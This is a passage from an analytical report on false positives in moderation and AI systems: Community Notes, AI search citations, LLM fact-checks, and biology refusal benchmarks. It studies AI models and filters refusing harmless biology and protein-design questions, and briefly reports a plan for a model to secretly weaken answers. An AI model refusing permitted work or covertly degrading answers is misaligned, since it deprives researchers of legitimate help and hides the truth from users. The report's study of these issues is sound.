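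Demotion leaves a post available, but mistaken demotions are harder to find and correct than mistaken removals. Meta did not let users appeal demotions, and it appeared to have no data on how many fewer people saw a demoted post. Without that figure, a company cannot estimate how much harm demotion prevents or how much it harms a researcher whose post is demoted by mistake.

### The accuracy of user-written notes

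X's Community Notes system makes its own trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes how the main part of X's algorithm predicts each rating:

Rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If people on one political side like a Community Note simply because it suits them, the viewpoint term in X's scoring model accounts for their ratings. The note's helpfulness score rises only if people like it more than their viewpoints would predict. X normally requires a score of at least 0.40 before it publishes a note.

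The algorithm also pulls the score towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

Helpfulness = average unexplained rating × k ÷ (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and "unexplained" means whatever is left after the other terms. A note with an average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one with an average of 0.6 needs 18. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a bad note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, 34% of the unpublished notes that passed every other main test had good enough ratings but too few of them. Notes on specialised papers are probably especially likely to be held back, because few volunteers can judge them.

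Published notes appear on X an average of 26 hours after the original post. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that these notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but most engagement has usually happened by the time a note appears. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 notes on health and found that 88% never received enough ratings for a verdict.

Notes that appear a day late are a poor defence against a claim that bleach cures disease, but they are a reasonable response to a disputed study, which readers can still see and judge for themselves. Notes don't seem to change what people post later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* compared the accounts behind 29,049 misleading posts that had published notes with those behind 28,886 similar posts whose notes were never published,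 and found no detectable difference in how often they later posted misleading content.

Community Notes on X are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. A University of California San Diego team, whose reviewers included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The results in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* work out to 200 accurate notes, four partly accurate notes on scientifically debated conclusions, and one inaccurate note.

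However, most of these notes corrected obvious misinformation, so the sample provides little evidence about how volunteers handle a contested finding. An accurate note can also be a false positive. If a cardiologist correctly reports a rare side effect of a vaccine, a note saying that the vaccine is safe for most people may be true and still make the post look misleading.

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether 634 health notes that volunteers had rated helpful cited relevant sources and represented them faithfully. Of these, 75% passed both checks, and 14% (89 notes) cited relevant sources but misrepresented them, for example by exaggerating a finding. One note that failed on relevance answered a false claim about vaccines and heart disease by citing an article that didn't mention vaccines. The post still deserved correction, so the 25% failure rate measures poor sourcing rather than wrongful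 notes. It suggests that volunteers often approve a note without checking its source, which would make it easier for a confident but mistaken note to appear on an expert's post.

Wack and Warren come closest to measuring a false positive rate. They collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Notes calling a post misleading appeared on 1.6% of the posts Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. But Grok makes mistakes, and in a sample of its "true" verdicts, a model from Perplexity disagreed with about 16%. If those posts were false and attracted notes at the 7.0% rate, they would account for about 1.1 of the 1.6 percentage points. The rate of wrongful notes could therefore be well below 1%. However, the posts covered all subjects, and users had chosen them because they seemed doubtful.

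Volunteers on X can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X shows such notes only to other contributors, so they can't protect accurate posts from unjustified doubt among other readers. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of these notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study. If a virologist wrote one to explain why a surprising result is correct, readers who doubted the result would not see the explanation.

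## AI systems that select, rank and summarise information

An AI assistant that answers from sources can keep a paper from readers without removing anything. It typically turns the question into one or more searches, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a few paragraphs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the AI Overviews in Google's search results, points out that Google's model, Gemini, then chooses and judges sources instead of the user.

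Leaving a source out is not an error in itself, since thousands of papers may bear on a question and an answer has room for perhaps ten. It becomes a false positive if a specialist answering the same question from the same evidence would have included the paper. Specialists will sometimes disagree about that, so these errors are harder to count than wrongly removed posts. They can arise at five stages:

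| Stage | Example of a false positive | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A filter for dangerous biology drops a paper on vaccine design | Nothing, though the model knows less about the subject |
| Searching and ranking | A sound preprint comes 30th in the results and the model reads ten | The sources cited, but not those passed over |
| Judging a claim | The model calls an accurate new result false | The verdict, if the answer includes it |
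| Writing the summary | The model reads the preprint but omits its main finding | Perhaps a link to the preprint |
| Refusing to answer | A safety filter blocks a harmless question about a virus | Usually a refusal or a notice, but only for the person who asked |

When a platform removes a post, it has a record of the decision, and EU law usually entitles the author to a reason. An author whose preprint is missing from an AI answer normally gets no notice and has no decision to appeal. The author may not discover the omission by asking the assistant the same question, because slightly different wording can bring up different sources.

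Small losses can also add up. If a sound preprint has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it has only a 66% chance of reaching the reader. If every stage instead favours well-known publishers, fewer papers may disappear in total, but they will mostly be the same ones each time.

### Sources that never reach the answer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes ways to stop a model from acquiring knowledge that could enable biological harm. The forum, an industry body, calls such methods common for language models and increasingly common for specialised biology tools, particularly through filtering of training data. A model that can search the web may later read a paper that was filtered out of its training data, but only if something prompts it to look for that paper.

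Audits have found that AI search engines rely heavily on established institutions. *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews concentrated their citations on a small group of institutional sources in answers about mental health. Explicitly asking for sources changed any source type's share by at most 2.1 percentage points. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) also found that ChatGPT mainly cited established institutions, though the study used only a small set of health questions.

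For most health questions, a careful doctor would want an assistant to rely on official sources. But such an assistant will also repeat those sources' mistakes, and it may miss a new finding until an institution writes about it. These audits sorted citations by source type, so they don't show how often the engines left out a sound preprint or a well-supported minority view. Measuring that would require questions where the best evidence differs from official advice.

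*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. Someone who uses only one of them may therefore miss a paper that appears in another. *From Prompt to Recommendation* also cites research distinguishing the pages a model visits from the pages it cites, and warns against treating the citations as a full record of what the system retrieved.

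In a study described in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 21 expert users complained that AI search systems don't show how they select sources. They also distrusted some of the forums, blogs and opinion pieces that the systems cited. Excluding blogs would remove a lot of poor material, but also the posts in which researchers explain or criticise new papers.

AI search engines also make the opposite error. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated, but it did not test whether those sources were accurate. A filter that removed them all would probably remove some correct pages and some human writing that a detector had misclassified as AI-generated.

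### Wrong fact-checks and the people who read them

An early experiment measured how a model's wrong verdicts affect readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw fact-checks by people, a third also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

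ChatGPT's verdicts were much better on false headlines than on true ones:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Among people required to see ChatGPT's verdicts, belief in the four true headlines it labelled false was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw no fact-checks (95% confidence interval: 6.89 to 18.67). Belief in the two false headlines with uncertain verdicts was 9.12 points higher. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this ability by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in the true headlines.

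The fall in belief was measured on only four headlines, and none of the 40 was chosen to test scientific content. The 20% error rate on true headlines is also out of date, because the model was weak by today's standards. When unsure, it often replied that it had no information on whether an event had happened, which a current assistant could look up. The effect on readers may still hold, because it depends on how much people trust a verdict rather than on how often the verdict is wrong.

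Later studies have tested newer models on more varied claims. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims when it had no outside sources. That answer is often appropriate for a new scientific result, but the results for the two false headlines in the earlier experiment suggest that expressing doubt can make people more likely to believe a false claim.

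Llama also refused to write some of the passages the researchers requested for or against a claim, and claims about COVID-19 seemed particularly sensitive. The researchers suspect that these uneven refusals bias the system against controversial claims. But when they slanted its search for evidence, the overall mix of verdicts shifted by no more than 4%, even though about half of the documents it retrieved were unique to each slant. This is only partly reassuring, because verdicts on individual claims can change in both directions without changing the overall mix.

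*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models in several languages and found significantly more errors on claims worded as factual statements than on those worded as opinions. Scientists usually report results as factual statements.

### Models that accept too much

Several models have been too lenient rather than too strict on medical and scientific material. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether 17 claims about causes in medicine were true. Most models accepted every true claim but rejected only 17% to 50% of the false ones. GPT-4o was the exception, accepting only 54% of the true claims.

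In the study, a "false positive" is the acceptance of a false claim, the reverse of a filter's false positive. The reported rates imply that only about six of the claims were false, so one different answer would change a model's score on them by about 17 percentage points. Depending on the model, only 11% to 58% of the papers it offered as evidence for its verdicts were valid. A researcher who asked such a model why it had rejected a finding might therefore get a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

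*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models judging research proposals were similarly lenient, rating proposals as sound even when reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, had given them low soundness scores. This happened across years, subject areas and levels of writing quality. The researchers suggest that models may give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and comparisons, and too little to gaps in how a proposal tests its main claim. If so, they could also undervalue a sound proposal that uses an unfamiliar method, though the leniency doesn't show this.

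These results seem to conflict with GPT-5.4's tendency to reject true claims from PolitiFact, but those claims often sound doubtful, while a research proposal or medical hypothesis can sound plausible even when it is wrong. If models judge claims partly by how plausible they sound, they will accept weak work written in a conventional style and reject correct but surprising results.

A model can also judge posts against a written rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a platform's policy as part of its input, so the platform can change the rule without collecting new examples and retraining a classifier. This would help when health advice changes suddenly. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that a dedicated classifier may still perform better on complex risks, and that the model is too slow and needs too much computing power to check everything on a platform. For its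 own moderation, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content a similar model examines. That model can clear an expert's post that a small classifier has wrongly flagged, provided the platform doesn't act on the post before the model checks it.

### Retracted papers

Retractions are easier to study than contested findings because a journal has either retracted a paper or not. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Without access to the web, the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted.

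The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a valid article retracted. Among 34,070 valid articles, they made 28 false claims of retraction when they saw only titles and abstracts, and 55 when they saw the full text. Thelwall concludes that there is only a small chance that a model will discount a valid study for this reason.

That is right for any one author, but a claim of retraction can still be wrong most of the time. If one in 1,000 papers has been retracted and a model screens 100,000 papers by title and abstract, it would catch about 15 of the 100 retracted papers and wrongly flag about 82 valid ones, so about five in six of its claims would be false. Even the models' correct claims often came with detailed but wrong explanations, so the explanations don't help to tell true claims from false ones. Checking the journal's website would prevent nearly all of these mistakes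 with little effort.

### Refusals of biology and chemistry questions

Refusals are easier to count than omitted sources, because a researcher can send the same questions to many models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three requests about designing or analysing proteins, and only the target changes within each set. In one set, the harmless version asks for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein. The second names a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the third names a toxin that the US government controls.

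They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

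"Dual-use" knowledge could be used for good or harm. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting the first percentage from the second. Grok gets the best score, 78.7 points, and Kimi gets only 3.8 because it refuses nearly everything. A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since Mistral's model refused only one of 75 attempts on a separate set of plainly harmful requests.

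The score treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, which is debatable. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin could lead to an antidote, and the researchers deliberately kept a legitimate research purpose in these requests. A toxicologist may therefore see some of the refusals that raise Grok's score as false positives.

The refusal rate for harmless requests more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Of the attempts run on both versions, 112 changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. Opus 4.7 refused no more of the dual-use requests than 4.6, which already refused them all. Nearly all of the Claude refusals gave the same kind of reason, which suggests a filter working from a few standard templates. The results therefore describe the whole product, including any filter around the model.

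Refusal rates varied with the task as well as the target. Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. These figures are for protein engineering, and refusal rates for ordinary health questions would probably be much lower.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, found that Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

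### What the system cards leave out

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards and announcements from 2026 show that an average refusal rate can be misleading. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, an older, less capable Claude model answered instead.

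At about the same time, a tester who posts as seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), including every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and the older model answered all 120. The overall rate depends on the tester's choice of subjects, but the results for biology are clear and are consistent with Anthropic's average. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, a filter that blocked all of them would have an average rate of only 4%, even though a user who asked only about biology would have every session blocked.

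In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, said the filter moved him to the older model at the start of essentially every coding session, even when he typed only "Hello". Coding tools often read a project's files as well as the user's message, so his work on diseases, rather than the greeting, may have triggered the filter.

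According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic then used expert advice to rewrite the filter's rules, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In August, it reported that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model had dropped by about 85%.

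The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, whether or not the request was harmless, so it isn't a reduction in the false positive rate. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, published in September, reports far better figures, but they come from a test run without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. The model refused none of the harmless requests made through the company's programming interface and 0.34% of those on its consumer site, across 16 sensitive policy areas and seven languages. In the same test, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the programming interface, although it had launched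 with almost all biology queries blocked. These figures describe the model alone, so a biologist can't use them to predict how often the product will turn down a question.

Fable 5.1 has a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A quick check of the model's internal activity picks out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity, and a second model helps decide whether to block it. The filter blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, but more than the filter on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic accepted a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at attacking computer systems.

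Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the filter was not meant to block that kind of request. Fable 5.1 lets people look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. If an analyst has a legitimate reason to examine a compiled program, the filter will still block the request. Anthropic will count that block as correct, although in the terms used for platform moderation it is a policy error.

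The current version, released in November, works similarly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models, but does not state how often this happens to harmless queries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. However, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without the safeguards around the model, so this result does not include harmless requests that those safeguards block. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be more cautious, and about a broader range of dual-use subjects, with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI wrongly flags a virologist, the model may refuse questions that it would answer for someone else.

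### Who finds out about a refusal

Users whose questions trigger a safeguard often get some explanation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells them that a check may delay or block a response, and that being notified of one doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. But OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5, says that repeated high-risk requests lead to an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. One researcher's wrongly flagged questions could therefore cause a whole laboratory to lose access, much as repeated strikes can close a YouTube channel.

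According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would limit its help with developing advanced AI models by secretly changing users' requests or steering the model's answers. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer might have assumed the model could not do better. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after heavy criticism.

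### A preprint that contradicts official advice

In a hypothetical case, health authorities recommend a second vaccine dose after three weeks. A cardiologist then posts a preprint comparing 100,000 teenage boys who followed that advice with 100,000 who waited eight weeks. Twenty boys in the first group developed myocarditis, compared with five in the second. A parent asks an AI assistant when their son should have his second dose.

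The assistant could leave the preprint out and answer "three weeks". That answer is short, agrees with the authorities and protects the parent from relying on a preprint that, like many, may turn out to be wrong. But if the preprint is right, the parent loses a chance to reduce a small risk from one in 5,000 to one in 20,000, and neither the parent nor the cardiologist will know there was a choice.

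Ranking the preprint lower is a compromise on an ordinary page of search results, because the parent can still scroll down to it. But if an assistant reads only the first ten results, moving the preprint from sixth place to twelfth has the same effect as leaving it out. A drop from second to eighth may change nothing, because the assistant still reads it.

The third choice is to report the preprint along with its status and the evidence against it. The assistant could begin with the official advice and then add that one study, which has not been peer-reviewed, found fewer cases of myocarditis after a longer wait. It should give the numbers and explain that the study did not assign the boys to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It should also mention that waiting means five more weeks with only one dose, and suggest asking a doctor.

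A careful report of this kind stays accurate even if later research refutes the preprint, because the study did find what the assistant described. The drawbacks are that the answer is longer, the model may garble the numbers, and some parents will put too much weight on a single study. Just calling the evidence "uncertain" would be a poor warning, since people's belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

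On balance, the assistant should report this preprint, because the study is large, bears directly on the parent's decision and concerns a known side effect. If a paediatrician asked what research exists on the gap between doses, leaving it out would be hard to defend. The assistant should not report a new preprint claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism in an answer about booking an appointment, since independent studies have already refuted the claim. If someone asks about that preprint directly, the assistant can describe it along with the evidence against it.

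### Safeguards and their costs

A company could set a separate limit on how often its filters wrongly block expert material. For example, its biology filter should block no more than 1% of harmless questions from working biologists. The company could meet that limit by blocking nothing, so it would also need a minimum rate for catching dangerous requests. RefusalBench already tests for both kinds of error in protein design, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that checks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests while allowing safe ones. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents described here don't set a separate limit for expert material.

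Anthropic has verification programs that give approved security teams and life scientists more permissive safeguards. These reduce false positives for the people who most need answers that sound dangerous. But vetting takes time, favours people with an employer who can vouch for them, and doesn't help a retired chemist or a student who asks the same harmless question.

Paired tests can reveal biases that an average hides. A company could test how an assistant treats research by writing two versions of a study's abstract with identical methods and opposite conclusions, or by changing only the name of the institution. If the assistant included only the version that agreed with official advice in 60 of 500 pairs, and only the version that disagreed in another ten, it would favour agreement by ten percentage points. RefusalBench uses the same approach when it changes only the target protein.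 Applying it to preprints and minority findings is still a proposal.

An assistant can reasonably express more doubt about a surprising conclusion than an expected one, so a difference between the two versions isn't always a bias. If a conclusion had a 10% chance of being true before the study, and the result is four times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, the chance rises to only about 31%. Equally strong evidence raises a 90% chance to about 97%. The test should measure whether the assistant mentions the study and how it rates the methods, since those should depend much less on the result.

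Citations don't show which sources an assistant retrieved and discarded, but logs of excluded sources could. Each entry could record a page, its rank and whether the assistant read it. Ten million questions a day, with 30 pages per question, would produce 300 million entries a day, but auditors could work from a small random sample. The logs would have to protect users' questions, which may concern their health. Publishing the logs in full would also help spammers learn what gets a page cited. Even a complete log wouldn't include papers that the search never found or that a filter had removed from the training data. Many AI search products already show citations, but logs of exclusions for outside auditors are only a proposal.

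Giving authors a way to object is also only a proposal, and it would be the hardest of these ideas to run. Almost any author can argue that an answer should have cited their paper, and companies selling supplements would complain at least as often as cardiologists. An assistant also writes each answer anew, so correcting one may not change the next. It would be more practical to let authors report only false statements about their work, such as a claim that a journal had retracted it. Staff could check such a report in minutes without judging the science, and the company running the assistant could store the correction where the assistant would find it before answering again.
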